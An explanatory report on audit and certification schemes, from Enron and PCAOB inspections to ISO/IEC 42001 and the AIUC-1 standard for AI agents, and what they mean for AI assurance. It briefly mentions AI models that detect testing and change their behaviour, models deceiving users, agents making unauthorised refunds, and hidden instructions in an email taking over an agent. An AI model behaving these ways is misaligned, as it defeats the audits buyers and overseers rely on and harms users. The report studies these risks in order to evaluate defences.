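Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, risked its reputation for a single client. Defenders of having companies pay their own auditors argue that a large firm would not do this. The client was Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding enormous debts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that Enron paid Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design, and it could have lost both fees by objecting. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm could not be saved.

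Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, have a similar conflict, because the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top grades to many securities built from American mortgages, which then collapsed in value. Bad forecasts of house prices explain part of this, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the fees mattered too. At one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented staff who issued the ratings. The other study compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

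### Did inspecting the auditors help?

Congress responded to the Enron scandal by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards, inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The act ended more than 50 years of self-regulation by American auditors, according to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. According to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026), it gets most of its money from a levy on public companies and brokers, so it does not depend on fees from the firms it inspects.

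But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and oversees the PCAOB, had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. The United States therefore has re-checks, as in the Gujarat experiment, but not random assignment of auditors or payment from a central pool.

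Investors seem to have trusted company accounts more after the new oversight began. As it reached different auditors at different times, their clients' share prices began to respond more strongly to earnings news. This is good evidence that the accounts became more credible, but only indirect evidence that the audits improved.

The PCAOB's inspections look at the audits themselves. Inspectors record a serious deficiency when an auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. As the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte, this does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts are wrong. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such deficiencies at the six largest firms:

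| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the rates don't describe a typical audit. The rates also haven't fallen steadily since 2002. The combined rate for the Big Four, the first four firms in the table, was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It then rose to 26% before dropping to 8% in 2025.

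Ernst & Young credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, also reports "meaningful progress". George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, questions the results in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings from draft reports, but admits that he is speculating about a confidential process. The rates could also have fallen because inspectors changed which audits they selected.

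Kramer is suspicious partly because of other changes at the PCAOB. The SEC had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. The new chairman had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors*, 2026). In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Corso, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, 2026).

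However, the same organisation still found fault with a third of the audits it inspected at BDO and Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that it also faulted 66% of those it inspected at brokerage firms. These findings don't rule out the leniency towards the biggest firms that worries Kramer. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* reports that the SEC is also setting up its own group to pursue auditors.

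A falling deficiency rate could mean either better auditing or capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve those it is meant to check. The researchers in Gujarat could settle such a question by measuring the pollution. The nearest equivalent in finance is a company's later correction of its published accounts, which may take years and happens only if someone discovers the error.

### Who could pay for AI audits

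Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to use confidential information to examine frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust each audit. Philanthropists and the developers themselves now pay for most outside assessments. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result has less reason to soften a finding, but may still do so to win the next contract.

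They list other possible payers: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or the whole industry through a levy. They don't choose one, because there is little evidence beyond studies like the one in Gujarat, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. A regulator's pool would come closest to the Gujarat design if the regulator also assigned the auditors.

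Brundage and colleagues are interested in insurers because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But an insurer that has capped its cover in the millions has little financial reason to investigate a disaster that might cost billions. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, which combines AI certification with insurance and could gain from a market for AI insurance.

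Developers also control access to their unreleased models and internal records, so even an evaluator funded entirely by a charity may hesitate to publish a damaging finding for fear of losing that access. Changing who pays won't remove this pressure unless the auditor also has a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI auditors might struggle to stay below such a threshold because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would also forbid lead auditors from owning shares in the developers they audit, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing firms and developers.

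They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Governments would approve its standards, and it could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It might ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access as the first. To guard against capture, several governments would appoint board members, the funding would come from several sources, and many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Recent events support this part of the plan, because a single agency was able to replace most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Decisions may be slower, though, since several governments would have to agree on the standards.

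### Where AI differs from a chimney

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same technology. Some claims about AI allow a similar check. A second auditor can put the same dangerous requests to the same version of a model and count how often it refuses, or test whether unauthorised staff can copy the model. But small differences in the set-up can change the result, and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime. Evaluators have also not agreed on which capabilities count as dangerous, and often do not state the criteria for passing a test, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

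Other safety judgements cannot be checked by re-measuring. Two honest, competent auditors may disagree about whether a model would deceive its users in situations nobody has tested, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Paying them for matching a re-check, as in Gujarat, would encourage each to guess the other's answer. The PCAOB's method fits these judgements better because its inspectors check whether the auditor had enough evidence for an opinion. Inspectors using this method could catch an AI auditor who never ran the tests, but they might pass a well-documented audit that reached the wrong conclusion.

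Random assignment would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all qualified to do much the same work. AI has few specialised evaluators, and one that studies biological weapons can't easily replace one that studies deception. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, and these would suit AI companies better than a new auditor every year.

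Gujarat's auditors also reported to a board that could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and the plants most exposed to those penalties were the ones that cut their pollution. An honest AI audit would have a similar effect only if a regulator, insurer or large customer were willing to penalise a developer for a bad result.

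## ISO/IEC 42001: a management certificate that buyers already understand

Large customers already penalise AI vendors that lack the right certificates, at least by asking them more questions before a sale. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, fits easily into these reviews. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in late 2023. It has the same structure as ISO standards that purchasing staff have known for years, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.

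### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI. India has adopted it unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) contains the full text. The standard defines a management system as the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation pursues its aims.

For example, a vendor might want to sell a bank an AI system for drafting replies to complaints. Its senior managers write an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what. They choose which of the company's activities the management system will cover and set their own criteria for acceptable risks. Staff then assess how likely each risk is and how it would affect the company, individuals and society. They also carry out an impact assessment, which must consider both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, which might include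 bank employees sending out drafts without reading them.

To deal with the risks, the vendor picks from a list of 38 controls or designs its own. The listed controls cover an AI system's design, training data, testing, release and monitoring. They include keeping logs while the system is in use, recording where data came from, giving people a way to report concerns, and planning how to tell users about incidents. The vendor can leave out a listed control but must explain why in a "statement of applicability". It must also audit itself at planned intervals, have senior managers review the results, and correct the causes of any failures.

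The standard sets no limit on how often the AI may be wrong. Suppose the vendor decides that one misleading draft in fifty is acceptable because bank staff will check every draft. It can still earn the certificate if it has assessed the risk properly, its managers have accepted the remaining risk, and it keeps monitoring the system. The bank can learn from the certificate that the vendor has a working procedure for finding and handling errors, but not how many errors the model makes or whether the model ever deceives its users.

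### How a vendor gets the certificate and keeps it

The vendor hires a certification body, which must follow rules of its own. NABCB, India's accreditor, quotes many of them in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Some apply to every kind of management certificate, and others come from ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems.

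The first audit has two stages. Auditors begin by reviewing the vendor's processes, which helps them choose the evidence to examine in the second stage. A vendor that passes gets a three-year certificate, with surveillance audits in the first and second years and a renewal audit in the third. If a vendor wants to withhold source code or raw data as confidential, the certifier has to decide whether the audit can work without them. If it can't, the audit must wait until the vendor grants access.

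Between audits, the vendor must promptly report anything that might stop its management system from meeting the standard. The rule's examples include changes in ownership, key staff and processes, but not a new version of the model. The vendor's procedures should trigger a new risk assessment when it significantly changes its AI, but outsiders might not check that assessment until the next surveillance audit.

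ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the auditors, who each need at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, 24 hours of relevant training, and some experience of auditing management systems. Until 2027, a team leader may count three information security audits in place of the three AI audits otherwise required, probably because few people had audited an AI management system when the standard was published.

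The certifier is not allowed to sell its clients consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. This rules out the double role of auditor and consultant that Arthur Andersen had at Enron. The certifier still has a conflict of interest, because the company it audits pays it.

The certifier must also check that the vendor's chosen scope includes every significant process and risk relevant to the AI system. But a management system can cover just part of a company, so a vendor with several AI products may have a certificate that covers only one. A bank should therefore read the scope on the certificate. It should also ask for the statement of applicability, because NABCB's rules keep most other audit information confidential unless the vendor agrees to release it.

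Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A mark on the AI product itself requires a separate kind of certification scheme, as ISO (2025) explains in its introduction to ISO/IEC 42006.

Britain's national standards body, BSI, presented the new rules as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. BSI (2025) noted that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that many of them were AI developers themselves. It also reported that 63% of senior leaders in its survey would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them, but an ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't validate the tools. BSI sells certification, so it benefits from demand for audits and from rules that keep out less qualified competitors.

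The system for accrediting ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers is now taking shape. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) began with seven certifiers and had twelve more in a second group. Its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the pilot has since finished and that UKAS now treats applications as routine. By March 2026, American, British and Dutch accreditors had all approved BSI to certify against the standard. BSI (2026) reports that 26% of organisations say they are taking steps to align with it. That figure could include companies that have only begun to write a policy, so it is weak evidence of how many hold a certificate.

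### SOC 2 and the NIST framework

The bank may already ask vendors for a SOC 2 report. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) uses SOC 2 as an example of a voluntary check that became almost compulsory without any law, because large customers started to require it. SOC 2 is about data protection, so a vendor could get a good report while its AI gave customers bad advice. ISO/IEC 42001 covers more of what can go wrong with AI, including harm to people who are not the vendor's customers.

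NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers much of the same ground as ISO/IEC 42001 but is only guidance. A vendor can say that it follows the framework but cannot show a certificate to prove it. The framework puts more emphasis on measurement and recommends testing AI systems both before release and while they are in use. A vendor might use both, relying on NIST's guidance to design its tests and on ISO/IEC 42001 to show a buyer that somebody has checked its procedures.

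### Synthesia and its customers

Synthesia sells software that makes videos with AI avatars, mostly for businesses. In 2022, a handful of videos got past its content moderation, and state actors used them to spread disinformation. In response, the company banned non-enterprise accounts from making news-like and political content. It also let NIST attack its safety processes to look for weaknesses. In 2024 it obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and it says it was the first generative AI company to do so. It was audited against ISO/IEC 27001 the next year.

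In *Audits, not essays*, Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, argues that AI companies should win trust through audits. He writes that an airline or food company considering Synthesia wants to see its controls, how they match the buyer's own policies, and proof that they have been audited. Such buyers don't ask for Synthesia's position on artificial general intelligence. Synthesia used to answer their questions one customer at a time, over months. Its ethical framework of "consent, control, collaboration" was of limited help because buyers had to work out how it related to their own rules. Purchasing staff already knew ISO certificates, and Voica says that ISO/IEC 42001 sped up sales significantly.

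This is a vendor's view, and Voica gives no figures for the faster sales. He also wants policymakers to base new AI rules on existing standards and to recognise certificates, which would favour companies that already hold them. Still, his account of what buyers ask for is consistent with the questionnaires and contracts used in other AI purchases, and he has little reason to invent it, since his company spent money on the audits.

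It is less clear that the certificate made anyone safer. The ban on news-like videos dealt directly with what had gone wrong in 2022, and Synthesia could have introduced it without the certificate. The people the disinformation might have misled were not Synthesia's enterprise customers. A purchasing department looks mainly for risks to its own company, such as leaked data, lawsuits and damage to its brand. It will put less pressure on a vendor to prevent harm to strangers, unless that harm might also embarrass the buyer.

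Voica accepts that companies developing frontier models face different risks and may need different rules, but he thinks existing standards are enough for companies like his.

### What a certificate tells a buyer

A certificate may help a vendor sell its product without helping the buyer choose well. To see when it helps the buyer, consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose the bank is considering 100 vendors and believes 60 of them are sound, meaning that they reliably find and fix problems with their AI. It can't tell which 60, so before it sees any certificates, it gives each vendor a 60% chance of being sound.

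| Invented case | Sound vendors with a certificate | Unsound vendors with a certificate | Chance that a certified vendor is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound vendors seldom pass | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 54 out of 58, or 93% |
| Unsound vendors pass nearly as often | 54 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 54 out of 86, or 63% |
| Unsound vendors are keener to apply | 18 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 18 out of 38, or 47% |

When unsound vendors rarely pass, a certificate raises the bank's confidence from 60% to 93%. A missing certificate lowers it, since only 6 of the 42 uncertified vendors are sound. The bank learns almost nothing when unsound vendors pass nearly as often as sound ones. If they pass more often, as in the last case, a certificate should make the bank more suspicious.

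The calculations use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A certificate is evidence that a vendor is sound only if sound vendors are more likely to hold one than unsound vendors. That depends on both who applies and how strict the audit is. Economists call it adverse selection when the worst candidates are the most eager to take part.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) found the last pattern in a real market. TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites, and companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed its logo. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with the other sites in a sample of about half a million popular websites. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up for sites' mailing lists to count the junk mail and installed their downloads on virtual computers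 to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Of the 924 sites certified by TRUSTe, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 uncertified sites. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that could install itself without consent, disguise itself as a printer driver and delete competitors' programs.

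TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites reported about themselves, and those sites paid its fees. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any member to change its practices. Its members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. SiteAdvisor later judged none of the 28 members from January 1998 untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members from January 2006. Edelman suggests that the early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less honest members could later exploit because the public was slow to notice the change.

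TRUSTe disputed the study's assumptions and said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme, and that a database error had put another on its customer list. SiteAdvisor did measure things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. But a tool that was too harsh on every site would not by itself make certified sites look worse than others. The result also matters to any consumers who took the seal as a general sign of honesty, whichever rules TRUSTe was applying.

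A rival seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more thoroughly and did better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites were untrustworthy, though that sample is too small to rule out luck. The checks were slow, and the seal closed to new applicants after few sites had joined.

### A safety standard that did go with fewer injuries

ISO/IEC 42001 resembles OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard that required employers to run a safety management system but set no limit on injuries. If certificates for procedures were worthless, workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 should have been no safer than others.

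In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records with US government data on injuries from 1995 to 2016. Ten certifiers supplied records of just over 1,300 certifications, according to LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview about an earlier version of the study. The injury data came from a survey that employers had to answer by law. About 300 certified workplaces were included in the analysis, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. The researchers paired each with a similar uncertified workplace and compared how injuries changed in the years before and after certification.

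Workplaces that were already safer were more likely to apply for the certificate. In the earlier version, each additional case of injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds that a workplace would adopt the standard within two years, or 36% lower odds if the case caused lost working time. The certificate would therefore have helped buyers identify safer workplaces even if adopting the standard had not improved safety.

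But injuries also fell after certification. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that certification cut total cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. The matched comparison makes it unlikely that a general decline in injuries explains this, but it cannot fully rule out other causes. For example, a workplace may seek certification just as a new manager starts to take safety seriously, and the drop in injuries would then be due to the manager rather than the certificate. Two smaller studies in Spain found that the organisations applying for certification had worse injury records, so the selection effect may not hold everywhere.

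LRQA and BSI sell certificates, so they had reason to publicise the result. But the researchers worked at Harvard and Duke, and their injury data came from the government.

ISO/IEC 42001 could turn out like either scheme. Its auditors have to gather evidence themselves, whereas TRUSTe relied mostly on its members' answers. The expense and effort may also deter vendors that have no real procedures to show. But if large customers start to insist on the certificate, vendors will apply whether or not they care about safety, and buyers will learn less about a vendor's motives from seeing that it has one.

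Many AI failures are also harder to detect than injuries. An employer usually finds out when a worker is hurt and can then follow its safety procedures. If a model misleads users in ways they don't notice, the vendor may hold regular reviews for years without learning of the problem. Researchers who wanted to repeat the OHSAS study for AI would also have trouble finding the data. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the United States has no standardised, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures.

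### Ranking systems by how far buyers can trust them

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification to go further, so that buyers can rank AI systems by how trustworthy they have proved in use. They start from what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons. If buyers can't tell a careful company's AI from a careless one's, they discount both companies' claims, and the careful company can't charge more to recover what it spent on safety. Publishing more information may not help, because a company that documents its model's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who might sue it material to use against it, while a rival that says nothing avoids that risk.

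They propose that independent bodies grade systems on how they perform after release. A basic grade would use evidence that responsible companies already collect, and higher grades would require stronger proof that a system benefits the people it affects. They model this on LEED, which certifies green buildings at four levels. Companies could then compete for a better grade, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 gives them no reason to do more than pass.

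When they scored ten existing schemes and sets of guidance, they rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on independent assurance and on covering a system's whole life, but gave it "None" for evidence of real-world impact and for market signal. The market signal rating is hard to reconcile with Voica's experience, because his customers clearly do respond to the certificate. It makes more sense as a rating of how well the certificate helps buyers compare vendors. If every vendor on the bank's shortlist is certified, the certificates can't help the bank choose between them.

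Critics also object that management certificates reward paperwork. The objection has some basis in ISO/IEC 42001, where 25 of the 38 listed controls require the organisation to document something. A large vendor with a compliance department will find this easier than a small one with a safer product. But ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the management system is effective, so a company that doesn't use its written procedures should fail. The OHSAS study is better evidence against the objection, because it found fewer injuries under a standard that also consisted of procedures.

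Grades based on results would address the paperwork objection more directly, but they need results that somebody can measure fairly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues seem optimistic in arguing that this is feasible because leading AI companies already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers would only need to standardise and verify. The same paper warns that advanced models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Incident records can also mislead, because a vendor that looks hard for problems will record more of them than one that barely looks. Unless the certifier can search for failures itself, a ranking based on those records could put the careless vendor first.

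## AIUC-1: testing, certification and insurance for AI agents

Fire insurers in the 1890s had a strong reason to look for failures themselves. Electric lighting was spreading through American buildings, many of them wooden, and an insurer that misjudged a wire or socket might have to pay for a fire. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair. In 1894, with insurers' backing, he opened a laboratory in the city to test electrical goods. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

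UL's engineers tried to make product samples fail, wrote down what a safe product had to withstand, and published lists of goods that passed. Manufacturers could later put UL's label on those goods. An insurer could charge more for a building with untested fittings, so builders and shopkeepers had a reason to look for the label even if they never read a test report.

Officials came to rely on the insurers' work too. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association writes model safety codes, which have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. Most do, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set prices accordingly. Inspectors could then check for a label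 instead of testing every socket.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants to do much the same for AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as answering questions. It launched in July 2025 with a standard called AIUC-1, a certificate for agents that meet it, and insurance against their failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on insuring agents, names UL as a precedent. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist of AIUC describe an older precedent, the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin co-founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

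### From AI safety to security chiefs

AIUC's founders came from the AI safety world and companies close to it. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, studied at Oxford and joined Anthropic in 2022 as an early product hire, according to Upstarts Media. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from a company that sells AI testing, lists METR, the Center for AI Safety (a research nonprofit) and the consultancy McKinsey among the founders' earlier employers. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was among the investors who put in the first $15 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

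The founders chose to sell to the people who can block a purchase, especially chief information security officers, who run security at large companies. In *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview by Orrick, a law firm that helped develop the standard, Kvist describes AIUC's central problem as creating confidence between companies that make agents and their customers. The interview's examples of failure include a chatbot that invented a refund policy, which a security officer can worry about without having a view on existential risk.

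More than 250 security leaders from large companies now belong to a consortium that advises on AIUC-1, up from about 60 in February 2026. They can tell AIUC what buyers ask, and they may be more willing to accept a certificate they helped shape. But advising on a standard is much easier for a security chief than refusing a useful product that lacks the certificate, so the consortium's size is weak evidence of how many buyers insist on AIUC-1.

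### What the standard covers

AIUC-1 has six areas. The failures in this table are invented examples, and the last column is based on *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from the audit firm Schellman.

| Area | A possible failure | What the assessment looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | The agent shows one customer another's records | Access controls and protection against leaks |
| Security | Hidden instructions in an email take over the agent | Attacks by testers, and monitoring |
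| Safety | The agent gives a user harmful advice | Outside testing and human review of flagged outputs |
| Reliability | The agent invents a policy or uses the wrong tool | Tests for false statements and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | Nobody knows who approved the agent | Named owners, plans for failures and checks on suppliers |
| Society | Someone uses the agent to plan a cyberattack | Guardrails against misuse and threats to national security |

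These areas contain more than 50 controls, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive. AIUC explained how some of them fit together in *Response to Consultation*, its 2026 advice to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In its example, an agent might make a refund that nobody authorised. The company has to restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the number or value of its transactions, and log what it does. The company may also require a person to approve sensitive actions. AIUC's tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, to find out whether the refund goes through. An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 would instead check that the company had a procedure for handling this risk.

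The controls closest to AI safety researchers' worries may receive the weakest checks. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society categories. Mindgard, however, lists safety among the areas where companies must pass adversarial tests, along with security and reliability, but doesn't list society.

### How an agent earns the certificate

The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. It begins with choosing which agents to assess. AIUC's staff then compare the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and help it fill any gaps. Next they attack the agent with prompts modelled on real incidents. An outside auditor then gathers evidence and reports on whether the company meets the standard. The accounting firm Sensiba says the auditor has to examine the agent's actual code, configuration and logs. AIUC issues the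 certificate.

A certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC tests the agent again every quarter. It also updates the standard quarterly; in January 2026, for example, it added controls for voice agents. Quarterly testing suits AI better than ISO/IEC 42001's yearly surveillance audits, since a vendor may change its model several times between audits. But Mindgard found no published procedure for agents that fail a quarterly test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

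An agent can pass hundreds of tests and still make many mistakes in use. AIUC ran more than 5,000 simulations on one company's voice agents and more than 900 on another company's agent. Suppose that 900 tests were a random sample of an agent's ordinary work. An agent that fails 1 time in 300 would have about a 5% chance of passing them all, yet it would make more than 300 mistakes in 100,000 conversations. Real tests are harder than ordinary work, which makes a clean result more reassuring. However, many of them are variants of the same attack, so 900 tests may provide much less information than 900 unrelated ones.

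AIUC's help with filling gaps is useful to the company and may be the part of the process that most improves its agent. But it also means AIUC tests safeguards it advised on. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid them from selling their clients this kind of advice. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, but this doesn't separate AIUC's own roles.

Once an agent has passed, its maker can buy insurance. AIUC told Reinsurance News that the audit results determine the price and availability of cover, so safer systems get better terms. Coverager reports a limit of $50 million. The first policy went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and covers agents its customers use for work such as sales and support. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tells a caller something untrue.

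### Who has adopted AIUC-1

AIUC-1 gained much of its standing from firms that buyers already knew. On February 3, 2026, Schellman (2026) announced that it had become the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. Schellman was already the first certifier to win American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. ElevenLabs announced its insurance on February 11. By September, Sensiba listed Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other members of AIUC's auditor network. BSI also offers part of the audit, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

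In August, KPMG became the first Big Four accounting firm to have a certified agent (KPMG, 2026). Its announcement lists the coding tools Cursor and Lovable and the legal AI company Harvey as other certificate holders. KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture, an internal tool that interviews staff by voice to record their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at KPMG, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said that it did not remove the risks and that some agents don't need one.

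The most important endorsement came in October from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, which also governs SOC 2 reports. The AICPA and AIUC describe their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*), so a buyer could learn both how a vendor protects data and how its agent behaves under attack. In November the accounting software company BlackLine announced that it too had earned AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

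An article in the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, argues for letting accountants evaluate AI because they have licences they can lose, rules about independence from clients, and long experience of signing reports that strangers rely on. Purchasing staff have also handled accountants' SOC 2 reports for years, so the format is familiar to them. AIUC needs accountants' credibility more than an older certifier would, because it accredits its own auditors. Before fully accrediting Sensiba, for example, AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a maker of customer service AI (Sensiba, 2026).

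But a licence doesn't guarantee careful work. BDO and Grant Thornton are licensed too, and Ho and Flook's figures show that the PCAOB has repeatedly found serious deficiencies in their financial audits. Accountancy training also doesn't qualify someone to judge whether an attack on an agent was realistic. AIUC, which runs the tests, still makes that judgement.

### One company with four jobs

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that gave inflated grades to the borrowers who paid them. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that combining these jobs creates a conflict of interest at every step. A standard that is too hard to meet means fewer certified agents, and so fewer customers for the insurance.

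The vendor also has influence, because it chooses and pays its auditor. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. A software company could certify a simple help-desk assistant and display the certificate beside a riskier agent that can move money.

A buyer can guard against this by asking which model versions, tools and data the audit covered. AIUC seems to agree that these details matter. It proposed a definition of "AI agent" to the Financial Stability Board and urged banks to reassess an agent when its model, tools or permissions change. It also said that checking the underlying model alone could not show whether a company had its agent under control.

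AIUC responds to the charge of a conflict of interest by arguing that it would lose money if agents it had carelessly certified failed. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". UL didn't sell insurance, but insurers helped set it up because they expected to pay for the fires it failed to prevent.

AIUC's exposure appears to be smaller than this answer implies. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC designs the policies, sets prices and earns commission, but is not a licensed insurer and relies on one to pay the claims. Mindgard names Beazley, a specialist insurer, as one such partner. In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC also credits "leading insurers" with offering the cover.

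In an example with invented numbers, a vendor pays a $200,000 premium. AIUC keeps $40,000 of it and receives a $10,000 bonus if claims stay low. If the agent then causes a $10 million loss, the insurer pays for it, and AIUC loses its bonus and perhaps some future business. The greater risk to AIUC is that the insurer might end the partnership after several such losses. That risk is a good reason to test carefully, but it depends on the insurer noticing poor tests, which may take years if failures are rare.

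AIUC's incentive is even weaker when a company gets the certificate without buying the insurance, which is optional. If that company's agent fails, neither AIUC nor its partners pay anything, and AIUC risks only its reputation. Buyers who are reassured by AIUC's stake in the result should ask whether the agent is insured, and for how much.

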